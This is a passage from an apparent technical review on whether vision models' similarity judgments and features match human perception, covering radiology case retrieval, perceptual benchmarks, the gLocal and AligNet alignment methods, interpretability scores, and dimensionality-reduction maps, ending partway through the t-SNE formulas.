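Well-chosen examples can also help people catch a model's errors. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared plain nearest neighbours with neighbours chosen to be typical of their class. Non-experts judged the model's predictions more accurately with the typical examples, particularly when the model was wrong. This is probably because an unusual neighbour can make a wrong label look plausible, while a typical one makes the mismatch easier to see. Trust and satisfaction did not differ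 significantly between the two groups, so asking people what they thought of the examples would not have shown which kind worked better.

### Similar cases for radiologists

Liu and colleagues hoped that their results would persuade experts to take part in later studies. Some of the same researchers have since worked with radiologists on prostate scans. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* that experiments with experts remain rare because such studies are complex to organise and hard to make realistic.

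Experts share some sense of which X-rays are alike, and current models do not seem to capture it. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists each chose which of two chest X-rays was clinically more similar to a reference. They agreed on 73 of 100 such triplets. Eighteen public image models, both medical and general, matched one radiologist's choices on 42.7 to 51.3 percent of 300 triplets, where guessing would match 50 percent. Seven models trained on X-ray findings did no better. The test was hard because the researchers drew the X-rays at random, and exactly one candidate shared a finding with the reference in only 77 triplets. But the models did not beat guessing on those 77 either.

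The same study found that a label-trained model's nearest neighbours change a lot when the model is retrained. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained models on the same X-rays and labels, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Two such models shared only 6 to 10 percent of an X-ray's nearest neighbours. Pairs of models trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image, shared 41 to 80 percent. If a hospital retrained its classifier, doctors could therefore see almost entirely different "similar cases" for the same patient, even if the diagnoses stayed just as accurate.

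Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that a loss based on labels fixes only the directions that separate the findings and leaves the rest of the space largely unconstrained, though they did not test this on the trained models. Their results for the public models fit the idea that distances can change while the useful information stays. Two public models shared on average only 9 percent of an X-ray's nearest neighbours, yet with a linear map between their representations, a classifier built for one kept 98.7 percent of its original score when used on the other. Earlier work found that separately trained networks have similar distances overall, which can be true even when the closest neighbours differ. Triplets might make neighbours more stable because they constrain distances directly, but Liu and colleagues did not compare neighbours across retrained models.

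Despite these problems, similar cases can help experts. Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, gave 36 radiologists a tool for finding similar scans of the eye socket. Each radiologist diagnosed eight patients, four with the tool and four without, and could use the web and reference works for all eight. They were right 63.2 percent of the time without the tool and 73.6 percent with it, a barely significant difference. The tool's model was trained with ArcFace, a loss that groups images by label, rather than on human similarity judgments.

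Differences between the tasks could explain why this result seems to conflict with the butterfly result, where a label-trained model chose worse examples than chance. The radiologists' tool covered 77 diagnoses, so its model could not do well by sorting images into two tight groups. Its users could also browse many cases and learn from the names of the diagnoses, while Liu and colleagues' participants saw two pictures. Rumberger and colleagues did not test whether similarity judgments from radiologists would improve the tool further.

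With the tool, accuracy rose for 21 of the 48 patients, stayed the same for 18 and fell for 9. For three patients, two of the three radiologists without the tool were right, but none of the three with it were. Rumberger and colleagues warn that readers may take a retrieved case as stronger evidence than it is. When the tool was available, radiologists used it as their only reference in 71 percent of readings. A smaller study of lung scans, *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, found accuracy of 53.6 percent with a similar tool and 35.7 percent without, but it had only three readers, too few to show more than a trend.

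Part of the danger is that similar-looking scans can show different diseases. In *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT*, the lung scans a system retrieved scored 4.37 out of 5 for visual similarity. In a separate check, the retrieved scans matched the query's broad disease type 94 percent of the time when the patient had interstitial lung disease, a group of diseases that inflame or scar the lungs, but only 64 percent when the patient did not. A system trained to match similar-looking scans could therefore do well on triplet judgments and still show a doctor cases of the wrong disease.

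Labels are too coarse to solve this. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) points out that two chest scans labelled as showing a mass can show unrelated abnormalities. It instead pairs images by the type of abnormality and the context described in the case reports. *RadIR* (2025) trains a search system to rank images by how similar their radiology reports are. Both approaches use experts' knowledge without paying experts to judge thousands of triplets, but the reports leave out anything their authors didn't think worth writing down.

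Even a perfect record of expert judgments would not determine which cases to show, because what experts look for depends on their task. As Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mind the gap*, a radiologist making a diagnosis cares about a lesion's shape and confirmed cause, while one checking whether a treatment works cares about how the lesion's volume has changed. Current systems combine all of this into a single measure of distance between cases, and none lets the doctor choose which kind of similarity to search by.

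## Do more accurate vision models judge similarity as people do?

An ordinary classifier can choose poor look-alikes because its training never compares its distances between images with people's similarity judgments. For everyday photographs, greater accuracy doesn't bring the two closer, so stronger classifiers don't remove the need to collect triplet judgments. However, the evidence for small differences between images looks different from the evidence for large ones.

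Four datasets of human similarity judgments range from fine-grained to coarse. Fine-grained judgments compare pictures of nearly the same thing, such as deciding which of two damaged copies of a photograph looks closer to the original. People can make these judgments just by looking. Coarse judgments compare different things, such as picking the odd one out among an aeroplane, an elephant and a football, and depend mostly on what people know about the objects.

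| Dataset | What people see | What they choose |
|---|---|---|
| BAPPS | A small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies | The copy closer to the original |
| NIGHTS | A computer-generated picture and two variants with a different pose, layout, colour or number of objects | The variant closer to the original |
| THINGS | Three different objects out of 1,854 | The odd one out |
| Levels | Three photographs from three categories, from one category, or two from one and one from another | The odd one out |

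Colin and colleagues compared six vision models and found that only agreement with people on coarse similarity was associated with features that people understood well.

### Distorted patches

ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, was for years the standard test of image classifiers. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, trained hundreds of networks on it and then tested them on BAPPS, without training them on any human judgments. For each patch, let p be the share of people who chose copy 1, and let d₀ and d₁ be the network's distances from the original to the two copies. The network scores

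s = p · 1(d₀ > d₁) + (1 − p) · 1(d₁ > d₀)

with half a point for a tie. If four of five people chose copy 1, a network that places copy 1 closer scores 0.8 and one that places copy 0 closer scores 0.2. The average, multiplied by 100, is the Perceptual Score. It has a narrow range because people often disagree: an untrained network scores 64.3, and the human level is 73.9.

AlexNet, a network from 2012, had a Perceptual Score of 68.9, higher than any of the modern networks with their usual settings. ResNet-18 classified 52.0 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly and scored 68.5, while the more accurate EfficientNet-B5 (66.3 percent) scored 67.2. When Kumar and colleagues made ResNets shallower, the score rose to 69.1 with six layers, but with fewer than six both the score and the accuracy fell. During training, ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 matched people's similarity judgments best after a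 few passes through the data, when they still got most photographs wrong, and matched them less well as their accuracy improved.

The decline is consistent but small. The 1.3-point gap between ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B5 is about a seventh of the gap between an untrained network and a person. Kumar and colleagues describe a trade-off frontier between accuracy and Perceptual Score, but it includes only networks trained on labels. Networks also trained on human judgments might do better on both measures.

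Kumar and colleagues looked for a cause and did not find one:

- Other ways of computing distance raised the scores, but the rise and fall remained.
- The best layer for matching people was the same at every depth, and deeper networks did worse even at that layer.
- Training on fewer categories narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 without closing it.
- Removing skip connections, the shortcuts that carry activations past some layers, left the pattern unchanged.
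- ResNet-6 relied more on fine detail in the image than ResNet-200 did, the opposite of what one might expect.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the most natural explanation, that a good classifier becomes insensitive to distortions because a blurred dog is still a dog. As ResNet-200 trained, its score fell, but the average difference between its distances from the original image to the two distorted copies stayed about the same. The network was therefore still sensitive to distortions, but may have weighted them differently than people do. In support of this, training a linear layer on the BAPPS judgments to reweight the networks' features reduced ResNet-6's lead over ResNet-200 from 1.5 points to 0.8.

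The pattern also holds for vision transformers, the design behind most large vision models today. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested them on TID2013, which contains 25 photographs, copies of each with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and people's ratings of the copies' quality. They compared these ratings with the distance between each model's representations of a photograph and its distorted copy. Larger models matched people's ratings less closely. Training on ten times as many different photographs made little difference when the total number of images seen stayed the same, but repeating the same photographs more often made the match worse.

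Stronger data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each photograph, also lowered agreement. This makes sense because augmentation trains a model to give the same answer despite visible changes. Regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, had the same effect. These results come from only 25 photographs and from distances measured at the encoder's output, whereas the ResNets in the earlier study matched people best one stage before the last.

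### The odd one out

Training on labels constrains coarse similarity even less. A classifier only has to separate its categories, so it may represent tabby cats as closer to raccoons than to other cats and still label every image correctly.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that making ImageNet classifiers larger improved their accuracy but did not consistently improve their agreement with people's odd-one-out choices. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report that the smallest of three vision transformers agreed with people 39.3 percent of the time on THINGS, while the two larger ones agreed 34.9 and 34.8 percent of the time. Guessing would give 33.3 percent, and people's own consistency sets a ceiling of 66.7 percent.

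A model's training data matters more than its size. DINOv2, trained on a larger collection of unlabeled images, reached 51.2 percent. On Levels, Google's large multimodal models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better. Newer models have since replaced both, but their results suggest that learning from language as well as images did not by itself produce human-like similarity judgments.

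### Putting human judgments back in

The simplest remedy leaves the network alone and applies a linear map to its finished representation, replacing each x with Wx + b. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, fitted such maps to the THINGS choices. If S(a,b) is the similarity of images a and b after the map, the probability that they are the most similar pair in their triplet is

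p(a,b) = exp S(a,b) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp S over all three pairs in the triplet.

The alignment loss, L_global, is the average of −log p for the pairs people chose. If the chosen pair has a similarity of 2 and the other two have similarities of 1 and 0, then p is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41.

The "naive" version minimises L_global + λ‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. This penalty prevents overfitting, but it also pulls W towards zero in directions that don't help to fit the human judgments. The map therefore flattens directions that distinguish one tree from another if they don't help to distinguish trees from teapots.

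The gLocal method changes what the penalty preserves:

(1 − α) · L_global + α · L_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

The last term pulls W towards cI, a map that scales every direction by the same amount c and so preserves relative distances. The middle term helps preserve each image's neighbourhood. It turns the image's similarities to all other images into shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the closest images, and penalises any difference between the shares before and after the map. The weight α sets the balance between matching human judgements and preserving the original neighbourhoods.

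For one version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the results were:

| | Original | Naive map | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS, % | 46.71 | 60.13 | 60.05 |
| Accuracy with five labelled examples per class, % | 67.71 | 47.62 | 69.91 |
| Anomaly detection score | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

The naive map raised human agreement by 13 points but lowered accuracy by 20 points, while gLocal raised agreement by nearly as much and slightly improved accuracy. The naive map did improve anomaly detection, the task of spotting images that don't belong to a given class, for two of the three CLIP models in the comparison.

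The loss of accuracy is consistent with the earlier proof that an output head can undo any invertible linear change, because this classifier had only five examples per class and a penalty on large weights. It would have needed very large weights to use a direction that the map had almost flattened, and it had too little data to justify such weights.

The naive map left the nearest neighbour unchanged for 12.2 percent of ImageNet images, compared with 76.3 percent for gLocal. A version with the cI penalty but without L_local reached 73.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from the penalty, which keeps the map from flattening directions.

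gLocal helped most when a task depended on broad categories. On a test where the model has to recognise a category from members it has not seen, accuracy rose from 65.3 to 71.9 percent. On CIFAR-100, with 100 specific classes, it rose by less than a point for the same model and fell slightly for two other CLIP models. Networks trained only on ImageNet did not improve consistently. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that those networks lack the concepts people use to organise objects, in which case no linear map could supply them.

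### Teaching other models

AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) present in the journal version of *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, changes the networks themselves. It has three steps:

1. Fit a linear map to a strong image-and-text model, SigLIP, to make a teacher. Instead of only the answer people chose, the teacher learns estimated probabilities for all three possible answers, so it also learns where people are unsure. Its agreement on THINGS rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent.
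2. Sort ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters with the teacher's representation. Make ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probabilities for each.
3. Fine-tune other models, the students, to reproduce those probabilities, a procedure known as distillation.

The student's loss is

KL(teacher ‖ student) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher and grows as their probabilities become more different. The second term keeps the student's weights θ close to their original values θ₀, for the same reason that gLocal keeps W close to cI.

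On the coarse triplets in Levels, the students agreed with people 36 to 57 percent of the time before this training and 66 to 69 percent after it. The later figures are higher than the 61.9 percent agreement among people, which is possible because the target is the majority's choice and individuals often differ from it. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On these triplets, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

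In the preprint, Muttenthaler and colleagues also distilled the original SigLIP, without the map fitted to human choices, to separate the effect of the human judgments from the effect of copying a stronger model. The figures are percentages of agreement on THINGS.

| Student | Before | Copying the original SigLIP | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
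| SigLIP, smaller version | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |

For the ImageNet classifier, about half of the gain came from copying SigLIP. For the other two, nearly all of it came from the human judgments.

The students also did better at ordinary tasks. With a single labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, DINOv2's accuracy rose 2.7-fold. All the models improved on BREEDS, where the training and test photographs share the same categories but show different kinds of animals or objects within them. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people tend to get right.

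For example, in the original ImageNet transformer, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. After the training, they lay closer to other animals. Given one picture of a lizard as an example of "animal", the model could then be better at recognising fish and dogs as animals.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

AligNet and gLocal both use coarse judgments. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) used NIGHTS instead and found a different pattern of gains and losses. They fine-tuned several vision models with almost the same triplet loss as in the butterfly study, but with cosine distance and a margin of 0.05.

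Counting improved in 35 of 36 comparisons. On one dataset, the average error in estimating the number of objects in a picture from DINOv2's nearest neighbours fell from 1.18 objects to 0.84. Every model improved at instance retrieval, which here meant finding a shop's photograph of a garment from a customer's snapshot. A combination of three models ranked the right garment first 23.4 percent of the time, up from 13.5 percent. Segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or region, improved on 16 of 20 measures. All four declines were for DINOv2, on datasets that had played a part in its original training. Depth estimates improved in 27 of 36 cases.

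Classification of natural photographs and fine-grained classification, such as telling similar species apart, did not improve and often got worse. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that images which look alike to people may belong to different categories. For example, people would call pictures of two small brown birds in the same pose similar even if the birds were different species. Training on that judgment moves the pictures closer together in the model's representation, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish the species. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with butterflies and removed the triplets that conflicted with the labels.

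The effect of training on human judgments depends on the type of judgment. When Sundaram and colleagues replaced NIGHTS with the same number of triplets from THINGS, counting and garment retrieval got worse. This fits the same explanation. Someone choosing between an aeroplane, an elephant and a football has no reason to care how many there are, so training on such choices doesn't encourage the model to represent number. NIGHTS includes many variants with different numbers of objects, and people notice those differences. Triplets from BAPPS made little difference to either task.

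The type of judgment also mattered in a study of brain recordings. In *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used electrical recordings from people's scalps to work out which of 200 pictures they had seen. The first guess was right 20.6 percent of the time with DINOv2 as the image model, and 41.9 percent of the time with a version fine-tuned on NIGHTS. gLocal versions did about as well as the originals or somewhat better. People saw each picture for only a tenth of a second, so Rajabi and colleagues think the recordings mostly reflect shape, orientation and colour, which NIGHTS captures better than THINGS does.

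Training on human similarity judgments helps with a task when people attend to the distinctions the task needs, and hurts when it removes needed distinctions that people ignore. This harm can be avoided. AligNet improved DINOv2's recognition of cat and dog breeds even though the people who supplied its human data compared quite different objects, probably because the penalty on changing the weights preserved most of the finer distinctions.

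Another way to limit the harm may be to train on the human judgments first. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beginning with You*, trained an image encoder on NIGHTS before giving it 15 million captioned images, so that later training could restore any distinctions it needed. On 23 of 29 classification datasets, their model was more accurate than one that started from random weights, and its ImageNet accuracy was 18.9 percent instead of 15.1. Both figures are low by the standards of large models. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the human judgments, since any earlier training on images might have helped.

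None of these methods accounts for what the person wants to compare. AligNet uses the same distance for every purpose, which its developers list as a limitation. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites two findings from psychology. Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments depend on context and can be asymmetric, which no ordinary distance can reproduce. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can still predict people's judgments very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context. On this account, a system could keep the distinctions that separate the two brown birds, but give them little weight when someone wants pictures that look alike and more when someone wants to know the species.

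## Are the features of stronger vision models easier to understand?

A system can sensibly change the weight of each dimension, or explain the change, only if people know what the dimensions encode. Three studies tested whether dimensions are easier to interpret in more accurate vision models. One found that they get harder to interpret as accuracy rises, one found that they get easier, and one found no significant relation. The results differ mainly because the studies use different definitions of an interpretable feature, and partly because one study compared only six models.

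### Recognising what activates a unit

A unit is a single neuron or channel in a layer, so inspecting a network unit by unit means reading its representation one coordinate at a time. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understood 767 units from nine image models. For each unit, people saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it strongly. Colin and colleagues later criticised this forced-choice test. People were right about 80 percent of the time for every model. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand, and no newer model beat GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

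The new images in this test were among the most extreme in ImageNet for each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested two of the models with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and people did much worse. Someone can therefore recognise the images that activate a unit most without knowing how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

Testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would have cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the people with a formula. It relies on DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look, which its developers tuned to human judgments. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity of an image q to a set of examples E. If E⁺ and E⁻ are the strong and weak examples, q⁺ the right answer and q⁻ the wrong one, the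 probability of answering correctly is

p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺,E⁺) − s(q⁺,E⁻)] − [s(q⁻,E⁺) − s(q⁻,E⁻)]})

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5, and α sets how fast the probability grows with the difference. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such questions. For single units, these scores correlated with people's results at 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in people's answers allows. The formula also predicted new results, with people doing better than usual on the units it scored highest in two networks and worse on those it scored lowest.

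Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units from 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Better ImageNet classifiers tended to have less readable units. The correlation was −0.54, so accuracy accounts for a little under a third of the variation between models. The models differed mainly in their least readable units, and some had a distinct group that scored barely better than guessing. The most readable units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, so inspecting only those would not reveal the problem in a strong model.

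The same thing happened within a single network when Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as accuracy rose. They suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as the colour blue, which makes an image slightly more likely to show a fish, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognise. If so, the features that raise accuracy are also the ones that people find harder to understand.

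But the formula has the same flaw that Colin and colleagues found in the test it imitates, where people can choose the right image by ruling out the one that resembles the weak examples. If the weak examples all show corn, people can pick the image without corn and learn nothing about the unit. The formula also gives credit for this kind of elimination. Suppose both new images have a similarity of 0.4 to the strong examples, while the right image has a similarity of 0.2 to the weak examples and the wrong one 0.6. The difference is (0.4 − 0.2) − (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.4, so the unit gets credit even though the two images are equally similar to the strong examples. This flaw was enough to reverse one published ranking, and nobody knows how it varies across the 835 models. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes other shortcuts that can inflate automatic interpretability scores.

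### Predicting from concepts

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability Can Boost Its Interpretability*, found that more accurate models were more readable. Their score covers the whole representation instead of single units, and it measures how much accuracy survives when a classifier has to work from a list of concepts:

1. Collect a library of concepts. For ImageNet, the language model GPT-3 wrote 4,751 of them, such as "a sandpiper". Other libraries consist of 200 image patches or groups of patches.
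2. Find a direction in the representation for each concept, and give every image a score along that direction.
3. Set a fraction s of each image's scores to zero, starting with the smallest.
4. Train a linear classifier on what remains, and divide its accuracy by that of a linear classifier on the original representation. Call the result R(s).

The readability score is the average of R(s) over all values of s from 0 to 1. Among the 14 image models that Shen and colleagues compared, the score tended to rise with accuracy, especially between smaller and larger versions of the same design. On photographs of 200 bird species, for example, ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 63.4 percent and a readability score of 0.695, while the larger ResNet-152 had 68.0 percent and 0.780.

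Shen and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 through training on ImageNet. Their score was high at the start, but only because both classifiers were about equally bad. Later it rose with accuracy, whereas the score based on single units fell. Since the architecture and dataset were the same, the two studies probably disagree because they measured different things rather than because they chose different models.

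A list of concept scores can preserve accuracy without helping a person much. With 4,751 concepts, there are more scores than dimensions in the representation, so a linear classifier can usually recover everything in the representation from them, whatever the concepts are called. Even when s is 0.9, about 475 scores remain, so nine tenths of the range that goes into the average involves more concepts than anyone could take in. The relation with accuracy also held at sparser settings, so it isn't just a product of long lists. But a representation that groups images tightly by class would do well there too, because a few directions would be enough to identify the class. The result is useful to someone who wants to build a classifier on named concepts, but it is little evidence about whether people can recognise what a given unit responds to.

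Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned four models to raise a simplified version of the score, and all four became more accurate. ResNet-50 gained most, going from 75.66 to 77.36 percent on ImageNet, while the others gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points. These gains are weaker evidence that readability helps than they seem, because the simplified version replaces the concepts with directions learned during training, which need not mean anything to people. In a shorter run, ResNet-50 reached 76.62 percent with no scores set to zero, 77.07 percent with a tenth set to zero, and 76.67 percent with nine tenths set to zero. So about two thirds of the best gain in that run came without setting any scores to zero, perhaps just from more training.

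### Clicking on features and describing them

Colin and colleagues returned to testing people, using tasks that don't include a wrong answer participants could rule out. They compared six vision transformers, two of which are supervised, meaning they were trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, trained on large collections without class labels so that they can be used for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions.

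Colin and colleagues tested features instead of units. They found the features in each model's final representation with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many rarely active directions. They used the same 559 ImageNet photographs for every model and picked the three features that contributed most to classifying each photograph. People saw nine images that strongly activate a feature, heatmaps of where the feature fires in those images, and a synthetic image that also activates it. Some then took the clicking test, and others described the feature. The analysis covers 377 people who passed the quality checks.

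To score a click, let p be the share of pixels in the new image's heatmap that are weaker than the clicked one, and m the share that are weaker than the heatmap's average. The score is

0.5 · p/m if p < m, and 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

A click on a pixel of average strength always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. If the average strength is higher than that of 60 percent of the pixels, a click on a pixel stronger than 90 percent of them scores 0.875, and a click on one stronger than 30 percent scores 0.25.

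The table gives each model's median clicking score, multiplied by 100. The fit of a description is its similarity to the images that activate the feature, measured with a version of CLIP. Mismatched descriptions would score 0.19. The last two columns come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a shorter paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the clicking experiment.

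| Model | Clicking score | Fit of descriptions | Confidence, out of 5 | ImageNet accuracy, % | Agreement with people on THINGS, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 | 78.9 | 50.6 |
| ViT-S, supervised, smaller | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 | 78.2 | 47.5 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 | 78.2 | 50.7 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 | 83.9 | 43.3 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 | 80.0 | 40.8 |
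| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 | 84.0 | 41.9 |

People understood the features of ViT-B better than those of any foundation model of the same size, but the size of its lead depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using a different heatmap method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller supervised model dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

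People's descriptions agreed least for DINOv2, the model for which their confidence was highest and their clicking score lowest. In the older forced-choice test, Zimmermann and colleagues found that when people saw real photographs, their confident answers were right more often than their less confident ones for almost all models. Confidence may therefore help show which of a person's answers are more likely to be right and still be useless for choosing between models.

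### Does this rule out a trade-off?

Colin and colleagues conclude that the readability gap is not a trade-off with capability, because none of the correlations between readability and task performance was statistically significant. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of −0.48 with clicking scores and −0.60 with the fit of descriptions. For segmentation, the correlations were −0.54 and −0.77. They were close to zero only for a third task, deciding which parts of an image belong to the same object.

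The result of Colin and colleagues doesn't contradict a moderate trade-off, because it comes from only six models. With so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and a measured value of −0.48 is compatible with true values from about −0.93 to 0.54. If the true correlation were −0.54, as it was across the 835 models, a study of six would find a significant correlation less than one time in five. The earlier study of nine models also found no relation between accuracy and readability when people saw real photographs, and the negative relation appeared only with hundreds of models.

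Comparing individual models is more informative. DINOv3's clicking score is 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's, while its ImageNet accuracy is only a tenth of a point lower, so one model can be much more readable than another with almost the same accuracy. DINOv3 also beats SigLIP on both measures, and ViT-B beats CLIP and the smaller supervised model on both. If we ignore DINOv2's tiny lead in accuracy, ViT-B and DINOv3 are the only models that no other model beats on both measures. DINOv3 is 5 points more accurate than ViT-B, but its clicking score is 6.4 points lower, or only 1.4 points lower with the other heatmaps. Someone choosing among these six models therefore faces a trade-off, but a new model could still beat both ViT-B and DINOv3 on both measures.

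### Local features and human categories

Colin and colleagues found two properties that went with readability better than task performance did. One is locality, the degree to which a feature fires in a small part of the image. They measured it on heatmaps with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ the sum of their values and ‖x‖₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. In a heatmap of 100 pixels, H is 0 if all are equally active, 0.56 if 25 are equally active and the rest are off, and 1 if only one is active. Averaged over each model's features, locality correlated at 0.91 with clicking scores and at 0.99 with the fit of descriptions. A feature that fires on a turtle's eye gives people something to point at and name, whereas one that fires across half the scene leaves them guessing what matters.

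The locality measure and the clicking scores both rely on the same heatmaps, so poor heatmaps could lower both. But the scoring rule itself doesn't favour local features. Random clicks score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, and m tends to be larger when a feature fires in a small area, so random clicks on local features would score lower. The descriptions also support the same conclusion, and their fit hardly changed when Colin and colleagues compared them with whole images instead of the regions the heatmaps picked out.

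Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2023. Within each convolutional network, they compared how sharply a unit's activation stood out from its surroundings with how well people did on that unit, and found only weak correlations, between −0.24 and 0.14. People in their test chose a whole image rather than a place in it, so locality may have mattered less. Locality may also predict which models are easier to understand without predicting which units within a model are.

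The other property is agreement with people's coarse similarity judgments. Agreement with the THINGS judgments correlated at 0.84 with clicking scores, while agreement with the fine-grained NIGHTS judgments correlated at −0.41. This would make sense if people find features easier to understand when a model groups things into the categories people use. But Colin and colleagues calculated more than thirty correlations on six models, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The link between locality and descriptions would remain significant after a strict correction for this, but the link between THINGS agreement and clicking scores would not.

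DINOv3 was trained to promote local features, and it was as accurate as DINOv2 and considerably more readable. But it is only one model and differs from DINOv2 in other ways, so retraining the same model gives a cleaner comparison. Retraining DINOv2 with AligNet, for instance, raised its agreement with people on THINGS. If coarse agreement makes features readable, people should click more accurately on the retrained model's features than on the original's.

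## Two-dimensional maps of spaces with hundreds of dimensions

Heatmaps and descriptions help people understand one feature at a time. To see how a collection of inputs is arranged, researchers usually draw a map with one dot per input and similar inputs close together. People can view two dimensions, or three at most, while models compute with hundreds or thousands. The map is therefore a second representation, made for viewing, that doesn't affect the model's output.

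### What a flat map has to lose

In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from each other. They form an equilateral triangle, and the only point equally far from all three corners is its centre, which is closer to them than they are to each other. A fourth point needs a third dimension, and each further point needs one more, so n equidistant points need n − 1 dimensions.

Suppose we draw n equidistant items in the plane anyway, at a scale where no two dots are less than 1 apart. Then the largest distance on the map, D, satisfies

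D ≥ (√3/2)(√n − 1)

The proof compares areas:

1. Draw a disc of radius 1/2 around each dot. The discs don't overlap, so together they cover an area of nπ/4.
2. By Jung's theorem, points that are at most D apart fit inside a circle of radius D/√3. The discs therefore fit inside a circle of radius D/√3 + 1/2.
3. This circle must be at least as large as all the discs together, so (D/√3 + 1/2)² ≥ n/4. Taking square roots and rearranging gives the bound.

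If 100 items are all equally similar to one another, some pair will still appear at least 7.79 times as far apart as another on a two-dimensional map. With 10,000 items, the factor is at least 86.

Real data can come close to this case. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that distances in high-dimensional data tend to all be similar. They mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers. Multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all the distances, gave a fuzzy cloud without useful structure. Principal component analysis (PCA), which plots the data along the directions in which they vary most, did little better, because its first two directions captured less than 7 percent of the variance.

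### How t-SNE and UMAP choose what to keep

Two widely used mapping methods, t-SNE and UMAP, give up on most distances and try to keep near neighbours together. t-SNE starts by turning the distances from each item i into shares that add up to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all items except i. The method picks the width σᵢ separately for each item, so that the perplexity of the shares, or the effective number of neighbours, equals a value that the user sets. It then adds p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by 2n to get one number Pᵢⱼ per pair. On the map, where item i is at position yᵢ, the corresponding number is

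Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Z

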